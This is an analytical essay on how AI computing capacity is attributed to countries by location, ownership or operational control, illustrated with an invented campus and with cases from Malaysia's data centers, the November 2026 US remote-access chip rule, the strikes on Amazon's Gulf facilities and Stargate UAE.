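# Location, ownership and operational control in attributing AI compute to countries

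## Who builds, owns, runs and uses an AI data center

An AI data center is an industrial building, or a campus of several, that holds thousands of specialised chips and their power, cooling and network equipment. Companies train AI models there and run them for customers. One company can do everything from buying the land to using the chips, but often half a dozen organisations share the work, and they may come from different countries.

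Consider an invented campus called Larkfield, with seven parties from five countries.

| Party | At Larkfield | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | A port authority | A |
| Building owner | A property company | A |
| Power supplier | The national grid company | A |
| Chip owner | A local subsidiary of a state investment fund | B (the fund) |
| Operator | A cloud company | C |
| Tenant | An AI developer | D |
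| Chip vendor | A chip designer | E |

The right country to credit with Larkfield's computing capacity depends on the purpose of the count. An engineer planning country A's electricity grid will count the campus in A, because the demand falls there. An investor adding up national assets will assign the chips to B. A sanctions official who wants to cut a customer off from AI has to look to C, whose cloud company can close the customer's account. Someone comparing national AI industries may care most about D, whose developer trains its models on the machines. Someone worried about a coup needs to know how much of the capacity the plotters could put to their own use, and the right country for that purpose is not obvious.

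### AI compute and its units

AI compute means the processing capacity of specialised AI chips in data centers, excluding ordinary servers in the same building. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, uses the same definition in its *Methodology*. Compute interests governments partly because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that an owner can keep people away from hardware, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict.

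Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure (about 2,000 trillion) and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put worldwide deliveries at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents when the database opened. The unit doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so two sites with the same figure may not train a model equally fast.

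Companies rarely publish chip counts, so researchers use megawatts of electrical power as a proxy for compute. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) calls power one of the most useful proxies but lists its faults. Compute per megawatt rises as chips get more efficient with each generation. *Google Omaha* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents at that site on 237 megawatts and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028, which is 2.7 times as much compute per megawatt. Power figures can also refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power feeds the servers, storage and network gear, while facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, and Epoch AI finds it 20 to 50% higher.

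This example assumes that Larkfield has 100 megawatts of IT power. By Pilz and Heim's arithmetic, it would hold roughly 78,000 H100s. It would have about 124,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas (about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts). The example uses the second figure because a new campus would have newer chips.

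### What each party contributes and could withhold

Building contractors finish their work before the data center starts operating. The port authority supplies the land, and the property company supplies a working building with power distribution, cooling, connectivity, backup systems and guards. Pilz and Heim call this arrangement colocation, meaning that one company owns the infrastructure and other companies put their hardware in it. The largest cloud companies, the hyperscalers, generally own both the building and the hardware instead. A landlord could refuse to renew the lease, which would take years to have an effect, or stop the cooling and lock the doors, which would have an immediate effect. Neither would let the landlord run the chips.

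Much the same is true of the power supplier. If the grid company cuts the supply, batteries carry the load for a few minutes until diesel generators take over. How long Larkfield can then keep running depends on its fuel and the size of its generators. Epoch AI notes that generator capacity often matches a data center's peak demand but sometimes falls well short of it, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Some campuses have their own gas turbines, though nearly all eventually connect to the grid.

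The chip owner puts up most of the money. Epoch AI's cost model puts a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks, so the fund from country B would have paid about $2.6 billion of Larkfield's $3.8 billion. In return it gets title to the chips, which means the right to sell them, borrow against them, or end the operator's contract and hire another operator. It may well have no login. Epoch AI warns that when it lists chips under one technology company, outside investors or the site's developer may own a share of them. It also warns that a company may have pledged its chips as collateral for debt, in which case a lender could end up with a claim on them.

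Country C's cloud company is the operator, which means it runs the machines day to day and holds the administrator accounts. It works through the control plane, the management software that allocates machines and grants and withdraws access. An operator can therefore quickly withhold everything a customer wants from the site. A brief accidental outage at one Amazon data center in Virginia on 7 December 2021 gave some idea of the effect. It froze mobile banking apps, warehouses, security cameras and robot vacuum cleaners in the eastern United States (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025, *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*).

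Studies define "operator" differently. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) counts a company as an operator if it either runs a data center's operations or provides cloud services there. Its starting list of operators includes Equinix, the largest colocation company. By that test, Larkfield's landlord in country A might qualify alongside the cloud company from C, and the campus would then have operators of two nationalities. Under a narrower test, the operator is whoever holds the administrator accounts, which at Larkfield is only the company from C. The narrower test seems better for questions about who directs the machines, because a landlord that cools the halls cannot choose what the chips compute.

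The tenant chooses what work to run, within the limits of its contract, and provides the revenue. Customers usually pay by the hour for each chip, or commit to a minimum annual spend in return for dedicated capacity, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). The biggest AI developers are mostly tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. A tenant could withhold its payments, its staff and its models. It can also keep its data unreadable to the landlord and the operator by encrypting it and guarding the keys, which S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty strategic importance of digital infrastructure* treats as crucial to control. Tenants can also be landlords. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers.

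That leaves the chip vendor in country E, which no longer owns anything at Larkfield. It could refuse to sell its next generation of chips, or stop supplying spare parts and software updates, and few other firms could take its place. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify. But refusing to sell new chips would have little effect on the 124,000 H100-equivalents already installed. Richardson and colleagues make this point about US export controls. They would complement those controls with rules on operators, because operators can regulate hardware that has already left the factory.

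### The three counting rules

A counting rule credits a data center's capacity to a country. The three rules considered here are based on location, ownership and operational control, and it helps to specify exactly which fact determines the country under each.

The location rule attributes a data center's capacity to its host country, the country where it physically stands, regardless of anything else about the site. Larkfield's 124,000 H100-equivalents therefore go to country A.

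Under the ownership rule, the capacity goes to the home country of the chip owner's ultimate parent, the company or state at the top of its chain of shareholdings. It does not matter who owns the building or where the chip owner has registered its subsidiary. Larkfield's capacity therefore goes to country B. Epoch AI also ignores the building and the user in its figures on chip ownership, and when a developer rents chips from a cloud company, it counts them as the cloud company's.

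The operational control rule assigns capacity to the home country of the operator, again traced up to its ultimate parent, so Larkfield's capacity goes to C. The rule does not reflect that one party may have the power to use a data center while another has the power to stop it.

Each rule counts every chip once, so the choice of rule changes countries' shares but not the world total. For many sites, all three rules give the same country. When an American hyperscaler fills its own building in Virginia with its own chips and runs them itself, all three attribute the chips to the United States. If the building is in Europe, location attributes them to the host country, while ownership and operational control still attribute them to the United States. The rules give three different answers only when the site, its owner and its operator belong to three different countries, as at Larkfield.

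Countries D and E get nothing under any rule, which may look odd. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, does credit the vendor. Its three levels are the territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The third level is useful to a government asking whether it could keep expanding its AI capacity in a trade war. For the question of who could direct the chips already in place, the operator should replace the vendor. There is a stronger case for adding a fourth rule based on the tenant, because the tenant uses the compute. However, the arrangement between developer and cloud company at any given site is often secret, according to Epoch AI, and a tenant can use the machines only as long as the operator keeps its account open.

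### Legal claims over a data center

The counting rules are accounting conventions, but they correspond roughly to two of the grounds on which states assert authority over a facility. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman 2007) traces both grounds to the idea of a state as a defined territory with a permanent population. A state has jurisdiction over all persons, property and activities in its territory, and over its nationals, including companies, wherever they are. The American Law Institute's restatement of US foreign relations law, reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, describes territorial jurisdiction in nearly the same terms, as covering "persons, property, and conduct within its territory".

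Country A can regulate Larkfield because Larkfield is there. Country C can also regulate it to some extent, because the operator is a company of C. The United States and China already have laws that apply to their companies' operations abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* explains that the US CLOUD Act obliges American providers to disclose data in their control wherever they store it, and that China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues add that both governments could deny cloud services to people and organisations under sanctions.

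Country B's position is less clear than the ownership rule suggests. A company's nationality can depend on where it is registered, where it has its seat or, for some purposes, who controls it, and Oxman reports that states differ over which to use. Larkfield's chip owner is a subsidiary registered in A with a parent in B. In *Barcelona Traction*, the International Court of Justice held that Belgium had no standing to sue in a dispute over a company that was registered in Canada and did business in Spain, even though most of the shareholders were Belgian. That ruling concerned diplomatic protection, the right of a state to take up a national's grievance against another state, and it does not stop B from giving orders to its own fund. Still, B may have firm legal authority over the fund but weaker authority over the subsidiary that owns the chips.

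### From a legal claim to control

If C orders its cloud company to shut out the tenant from D, and A orders the same company to keep the tenant connected, both orders may be lawful. Overlapping claims of jurisdiction are normal. Some lawyers argue that the territorial state should come first, but Oxman does not present this as a settled rule. Some states have passed blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to cooperate with the enforcement of foreign laws.

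What happens at Larkfield then depends on which state can enforce its orders. Lawyers distinguish the authority to make rules, to judge cases and to enforce, a division that Ryngaert notes in his review of the American restatement. Enforcement is limited by territory: a state may not send its agents to arrest people, seize property or perform any other governmental act on another state's territory without consent. A can therefore send police to the campus, while C has to act through the cloud company, which has its headquarters and presumably most of its assets in C. C can fine or prosecute the company at home and rely on it to carry out the order through the control plane.

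Richardson and colleagues conclude that a government with jurisdiction over a data center does not necessarily control it. In their account, control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Legal claims alone do not show whether the company will cooperate. Police from A could hold every building at Larkfield and still need the operator's staff, some of them in another country, to make the chips useful to A.

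A domestic faction is a group inside a country, such as army officers, ministers, a branch of a ruling family or company executives, that seeks power outside the constitutional rules. It has no jurisdiction of its own, since jurisdiction belongs to states, but it may issue orders in the state's name and find people who obey them. To commandeer a data center is to take over the use of its capacity against the will of whoever normally directs it. A faction could attempt this by force, with the help of insiders, or both. Officers in A might control the ground at Larkfield but hold no administrator accounts, while executives of the cloud company in C might hold the accounts but command no soldiers. The location rule credits all 124,000 H100-equivalents to the officers' country, and the operational control rule credits all of them to the executives' country. Neither rule measures how much of that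 capacity either group could use, because both credit compute to countries, and a faction may command only a small part of what its country can.

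## Counting compute by where it stands, with Malaysia as the test

Country A has no login at Larkfield, but it has more say than any other country over whether the campus exists. A developer needs land, building permits and a grid connection from A, and needs them quickly. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), modelled a 100-megawatt AI data center in the United States. A one-year delay in opening, which a government can cause by holding up a permit, would cost $543 million over the data center's life, compared with $441 million for a doubling of the electricity price.

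Malaysia's data center boom is partly a result of restrictions in Singapore, which limited new data centers in 2019 because land, water and energy were short. Malaysia then overtook Singapore as the region's preferred site, according to Malay Mail's *Chinese companies fuel Malaysia’s data centre boom amid rising AI demand* (2025). Much of the construction was in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Johor has since introduced its own restrictions. Late in 2025 it banned two categories of data center that use very large amounts of water, and new projects have to show where their electricity will come from, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Selangor, the richest Malaysian state, asks for 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling.

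After a data center opens, the host government, or whoever displaces it, still controls the police, the courts and the power supply. A state can give up some of this authority by agreement. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data center that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM. The agreement binds Luxembourg, but it would not physically stop anyone who ignored it.

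### Easy to apply, up to the wall of the building

Location is the easiest of the three rules to apply because a large data center covers a lot of ground, uses as much electricity as a town and stays in one place. Its builder files for permits, satellites can photograph its cooling equipment, and cloud companies publish the regions they serve from because customers have to choose one.

Estimating ownership takes far more guesswork than estimating location. To estimate who owns the world's Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts with what Nvidia tells investors about its largest customers. It splits the revenue from those customers between companies using analysts' estimates, many from 2024, and adjusts the shares until they fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. For Elon Musk's company xAI, Epoch AI uses its own figures for the capacity running at xAI's sites, so that part of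 the ownership count is really a location count.

A permit or a photograph doesn't show how many chips a data center holds, and in Malaysia even the number of megawatts varies by source. In April 2025 Malay Mail, citing the trade association Pikom, reported 54 data centers with a total capacity of 504.9 megawatts. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, spoke of 117 data centers with a maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Only 55 of those projects were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026), which also cites a pipeline of 12,300 megawatts with a secured electricity supply.

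The minister's figure is not a usable measure of AI compute. At Larkfield's ratio of chips to power, and allowing for cooling and other overhead, 23,500 megawatts would support 19 to 24 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 15 million that chipmakers had delivered worldwide when Epoch AI opened its database. The figure is the total power that projects may eventually draw from the grid, and a former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators may contract for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price.

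Many of the servers don't contain AI chips either. A source familiar with DayOne, a Singapore-based landlord, told The Straits Times that TikTok uses DayOne's halls for ordinary processors rather than AI work. Pikom's figure of 504.9 megawatts also includes a lot of storage for social media and online shops.

The chips may also have left Malaysia. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and South-east Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. One of the pathways is transshipment through South-east Asia. A chip sent that way can appear in Malaysia's import statistics while it runs in a Chinese data center. Malaysia's government apparently does not yet have a reliable count of the chips on its own territory. It is drafting a law that would make data centers disclose their operators, locations,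 electricity use and imported chips, according to The Business Times.

### Who owns, runs and rents Johor's data centers

Johor has about 60% of Malaysia's data centers, and the landlords there include China's ZDATA, Japan's NTT and the American company Equinix. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the anchor tenant of a 110-megawatt building that Bridge Data Centres opened in October 2022, according to Light Reading's *Johor in Malaysia consolidates its place as a data center hotspot* (2024). Alibaba Cloud runs six data centers in Malaysia, three of them in Johor, and opened the newest on 19 November 2026, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026).

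| Company | Home or backer | Capacity | Reported customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Bain Capital (US) | 110 MW at one Johor site | ByteDance | Light Reading |
| AirTrunk | Blackstone (US) | More than 420 MW in Malaysia | – | The Straits Times |
| DayOne | Singapore | 2.3 GW of customer bookings | Oracle, TikTok | The Straits Times |
| YTL | Malaysia | 605 MW planned | US hyperscalers and others | Malay Mail, The Straits Times |
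| Alibaba Cloud | China | Six data centers | Its own cloud customers | iG |

Most of these companies rent out data centre space, so the table shows little about the chips inside. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have projects in Malaysia. Any halls there that they fill with their own chips and run themselves count as American under the ownership and operational control rules, and Alibaba's count as Chinese.

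Attribution is harder when more companies are involved. ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, reports that Aivres, a company closely tied to the Chinese server maker Inspur, helps procure Nvidia equipment through an entity registered in the United States. According to the report, the equipment goes to Aolani, a data center operator that rents the computing capacity to ByteDance. Counting by location attributes those chips to Malaysia, while counting by ownership attributes them to the home country of Aolani's ultimate parent, if Aolani holds title. Neither rule attributes any of them to China, although a Chinese company uses them.

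Another tenant, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centers but imports its own servers and AI chips, according to Malaysia's trade ministry. It is an affiliate of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. ServerNews reports that Bridge removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian data centers. On 24 November 2026, the United States put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related entities on its trade blacklist. Bridge, which is backed by American investors, could evict Megaspeed, but Megaspeed kept ownership of any chips it had there.

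ByteDance is the most important tenant, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much it rents. Several industry and government sources told The Straits Times that it leases about 90% of computing capacity in Johor. The source familiar with DayOne said that TikTok accounted for less than 40% of that company's bookings and that four of its five largest customers were not Asian. Both statements could be true, since bookings include halls that haven't been built yet. But all these sources are anonymous, and Lee Ting Han, who holds the investment portfolio in Johor's government, said he was unsure how much capacity firms barred by Washington were leasing. The 90% figure is good evidence that ByteDance is the dominant customer, but it is too weak to establish the company's exact share of capacity, let alone of AI chips. DigiTimes expects ByteDance's planned capacity in two Johor districts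 to reach 960 megawatts by 2027.

### Renting chips that never enter China

American export rules have stopped Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips since 2022. Renting them became a legal problem only later. A company outside China buys the chips and installs them in, say, Johor. A Chinese developer rents time on them, sends its code and training data over the network, trains a model and copies the finished model back to China, while the chips stay outside the country.

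For years the American government appeared to consider it lawful to rent Chinese customers advanced chips located in third countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that selling computational capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. An October 2023 rule barred the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly address whether this included a Chinese customer renting the chips.

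The Chinese developers Alibaba and ByteDance used this opening to move part of the training of their Qwen and Doubao models to data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, where they train on chips that non-Chinese operators own and run. Jacobs reports this in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, citing the Financial Times and its unnamed sources. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, was an exception because it had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips in China.

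The amounts are large but uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access to foreign data centers would provide about 24% of China's total compute by the end of 2026, with three quarters of those centers in South-east Asia, iG reports. According to ServerNews, the institute's 2026 estimate is about 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million. If capacity is split between regions in the same proportions as the data centers, about 750,000 of the 1 million would be in South-east Asia.

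ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives a lower share, roughly a fifth, revised down from more than a third in April 2026 after a new model of Chinese compute was built. The size of that revision suggests that none of these numbers are firm. The article also estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The Institute for Progress itself calls the rented capacity hard to measure, because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers.

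A location count credits the 750,000 to Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours, and so understates the compute that Chinese companies use by about a quarter. That is a serious error when estimating how quickly Chinese developers can train models. But the count is roughly right for estimating what the Chinese government could keep running after a break with the rest of the world, because the rented chips would be out of reach.

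### The American rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security now targets the rentals with an interim rule, which it released in mid-November and which took effect on 19 November 2026 (BIS, 2026). The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

The central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad if the supplier knows that the data center gives significant compute to customers from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is still covered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing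 performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is around 750 of them. At Pilz and Heim's ratio that is about one megawatt, less than a hundredth of the capacity of the Johor building where ByteDance is the anchor tenant. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, judges that the threshold covers almost any AI data center.

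The rule also covers chips already in place. If a foreign data center later starts to use its chips for a restricted customer, the owner or operator needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". American authorities have no police powers in Johor, so their control over installed chips depends largely on the operator wanting to buy the next generation.

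A second provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A single package therefore sorts chips by location, owner and renter. For now, it does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, ChinaTalk notes. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems like those social media companies use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That exemption could matter a good deal to TikTok.

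The rule may not last. BIS now says its 2023 rule already banned the rentals, which will surprise companies that relied on the earlier advice. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new law to regulate remote access. ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

### Malaysia's bet on both sides

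Malaysia had tried to avoid choosing between the United States and China, a position officials called neutrality. Tech Policy Press argues that hosting both Amazon and Alibaba gave the government an alternative if either Washington or Beijing threatened to cut it off, but also exposed data on Malaysian soil to the laws of both. When Malaysia introduced permits in July 2025 for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance American chips, Chinese data centers could still import such chips for use inside the country, according to Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia’s Move to Slow Data Centre Growth*.

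That position has become harder to hold. On 18 November 2026 Johari told data center operators that they must follow American rules to stay in business in Malaysia. His ministry later had operators told not to host or serve the seven blacklisted Megaspeed entities. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China.

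The rule that took effect on 19 November may decide whether ByteDance or an American company uses a given hall in Johor next year, but a count by location will give Malaysia the same total in either case. The episode also suggests that a host country's control is limited. Malaysia kept its authority over land, power and permits throughout, but its minister still told companies in Malaysia to obey a foreign regulator, because the next shipment of chips depends on that regulator.

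### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

A location count shows better than any other count which chips a particular missile could reach. In March 2026, during the war in the Gulf, strikes hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged two of the company's zones there. A zone is one or more data centers that a cloud company sets up to fail independently of other zones nearby. EnterpriseAM reports that Amazon said in September it could not restore access to resources and data that customers had held only in one of its Emirati zones.

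American ownership did not protect these buildings and may have made them targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain because it helped supply intelligence to the American military. If that explanation is sincere, the owner's nationality was the motive, and the location put the site within Iran's reach. An ownership table alone would have shown an analyst that the chips were American-owned, but not that they were more exposed than the same company's chips in Virginia.

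Amazon's statement concerned resources and data that existed in a single zone. Customers with copies elsewhere were better placed because software can be moved. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla, told EnterpriseAM that when one of Amazon's sites goes down, its services shift to another data center, usually in another country. A state that uses its own servers for banking or public services may have nowhere else to run those services. So a machine's location determines what happens to it, whoever owns it, but the loss to its users depends on what computing capacity they have elsewhere.

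Developers are including some of this risk in their costs. Security consultants estimate that fencing, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million per site, though these would not stop missiles. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, the Emirates tie with the United States for first among ten countries as a place to build, but fall to fourth if the war delays projects by a year and a half.

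### Does every other power depend on the site?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that location is the basic rule. The owner's title, the operator's accounts and the tenant's contract are useless if the building loses power or is destroyed, and the country that controls the territory can cause either. Everyone else at Larkfield can therefore use their powers only as long as country A allows it, so the compute should count as A's.

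The first two steps are right. Malaysia could cut power to every data hall in Johor by ordering the state utility to do so, though the halls could keep running until their generators stopped. The strikes in the Emirates showed that physical damage can disrupt data centers even when their owner has some of the best engineers in the world. Territory gives a state a great deal of this power to stop, meaning the power to halt a data center's work or deny it to others.

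The conclusion doesn't follow, because many parties can stop the computing. The operator can close accounts from another continent, and the United States can withhold the next generation of chips. Iran stopped part of Amazon's capacity in the Emirates without controlling any Emirati territory, and nobody would attribute those chips to Iran. Electricity is necessary for computing, but so are working software and someone with administrator rights, and nothing in the argument justifies ranking electricity above them.

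Holding the site also does not give anyone the power to use it, meaning the ability to make the data center run the work they choose. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host data centers will shape who controls AI and what values it contains. That may hold for the United States, which hosts the chips and is home to most of the companies that run them. Malaysia is a better test because it hosts chips that foreign companies run. If the Financial Times' sources are right, Malaysia has hosted training runs for Qwen and Doubao, and there is no sign that its government had any say in what those models learned. The government was still drafting the law that would let it find out how many chips the country hosts.

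A host can, however, try to get a share of the machines by threatening to cut their electricity. This is the strongest argument for counting compute by location, and hosts do bargain in this way. Selangor gets data center developers to provide local content, and Johor gets commitments on water and electricity. But those concessions come from companies that want permission to build, and they concern suppliers and utilities rather than compute. Once a data center is running, the threat works only if the operator would rather share the machines than lose them. An operator with sites in thirty countries can move its customers' work elsewhere and write off the building, while a company with all its chips and data in one Johor hall has much more to lose and is more likely to give the host access.

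## Counting compute by who owns it, with the Gulf campuses as the test

Ownership determines who bears the loss of a data hall, and who may move its chips to another country or replace their operator. A company can write off a hall in Johor more easily if it owns others elsewhere, and more easily still if it only rented the one it lost. The ownership rule assigns the loss and these rights to the chip owner's ultimate parent, which causes no problem when an American hyperscaler occupies the whole of a building it owns. The new Gulf campuses are harder to attribute because Emirati, Saudi and American companies share the buildings and chips and also own shares in one another.

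### What an owner can decide

People use the word "owner" for at least six positions, and different parties may hold them at the same data center.

| Position | What the holder can decide | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Title to the building | Who rents the halls, and on what terms | No say over what the chips compute |
| Title to the chips | Whether to sell, move or pledge them, and who operates them | Often no administrator account |
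| Ultimate parent | Who sits on the board of the company with title | Has to act through that board |
| Minority stake | A share of the votes, sometimes a board seat or a veto | Loses ordinary votes to the majority |
| Share in a joint venture | Whatever the partners' agreement reserves to it | Deadlock when the partners disagree |
| Lender's claim on the chips | Nothing while the borrower pays; sale of the chips after a default | Has to find a buyer or a new operator |

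The ultimate parent controls the machines only indirectly. At Larkfield, the state fund from country B elects the directors of its subsidiary in A, the directors appoint managers, and the managers sign the contract with the cloud company. To change the operator, the fund needs the directors and managers to cooperate. They usually will, because the fund is the only shareholder and can replace directors who defy it. But the process can take weeks, and if someone resists, the fund depends on courts in A to enforce its rights.

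Joint ventures complicate the count. Developers often put a campus into a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold one project's assets and debts, and several investors then buy shares in it. Suppose the fund from B held 51% of Larkfield's chip owner and a pension fund from country F held 49%. Crediting the majority holder with all the capacity would give B 124,000 H100-equivalents, while dividing it by shareholding would give B about 63,000 and F about 61,000. If three investors each held a third, none would have a majority, and an analyst using the first method would need another test, such as who appoints most of the directors.

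A minority shareholder can have more influence than its votes give it. Microsoft owns a minority stake in G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group behind the largest campus in the Gulf. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud unit Core42, said that Microsoft and the American government had heavily influenced the security regime under which G42 handles American chips, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). He said Microsoft gave its advice when it invested. Microsoft therefore helped decide who could access the machines, presumably less because of its votes than because G42 wanted other things, such as technology and a good reputation in Washington.

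In January 2025 BIS, the US export control bureau, split its authorisation for foreign data centers into two programmes. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), this was partly because different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the systems and use the compute. Companies in the broader programme would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, so BIS did not consider every location acceptable, even for a trusted owner. BIS has since rescinded the rule.

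### The headquarters test

Under the headquarters test in US export rules, a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to such a company anywhere outside the United States. The test usually gives a company the same nationality as the ownership rule, but the two can differ where nobody holds a majority. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads a note in the November 2026 rule on remote access as requiring exporters to consider control as well as shareholdings when they identify the ultimate parent.

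### Who owns what at Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus is a site of about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi, planned to hold up to 5 gigawatts of data centers. Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) warns that people often confuse the two. Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, for example, applies the Stargate name to all 5 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion with chips, so the minister's figure of more than $30 billion probably covers only the first gigawatt or leaves out most of the hardware.

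G42 is building Stargate UAE through Khazna, its data center subsidiary. ALEC, a subsidiary of Dubai's state investment company, is the contractor for the first halls, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. The partners announced the project in May 2025 and named OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the networking, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster for OpenAI, which would make OpenAI both an operator and the main tenant.

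The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. ALEC said in February that it had put up the building structures. In May the Emirati ambassador to the United States announced that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE, Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports. In August Khazna's commercial chief said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed, that equipment was being installed, and that the company would hand capacity to customers before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, had expected the first phase to be complete by the third quarter. But in late October The National still listed the 200 megawatts as due that year, and said it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

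The rest of the campus may look quite different from the original plan. After the March strikes on Amazon's sites, the Iranian military named Stargate as a target in an April video. The National cites a September Reuters report that the UAE was splitting the planned 5-gigawatt campus into a network of smaller sites with underground facilities and air defences.

If the 200 megawatts are IT power, and the chips are as efficient as those in Abilene, the first two buildings will hold about 248,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure includes cooling and other overhead, they will hold 165,000 to 207,000. Counting by location attributes all of them to the UAE. Counting by ownership depends on who holds title to the chips, which the partners' public descriptions leave open. "Built by G42 for OpenAI" fits equally well whether G42 buys the chips and rents them out, which would make them Emirati, or Oracle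 installs its own chips in Khazna's halls, which would make them American. Counting by operational control attributes them to the United States in both cases.

The export terms suggest that American companies will own most of the advanced chips in the UAE. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the US and the UAE had a preliminary agreement on up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies with data centers in the UAE. If that division held, the ownership rule would credit the UAE with up to 100,000 new chips a year. Deliveries to G42 began on a smaller scale. In November 2025 the US government cleared the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, one of Nvidia's newer chips, according to EnterpriseAM. That is about a third of the annual share Reuters had reported.

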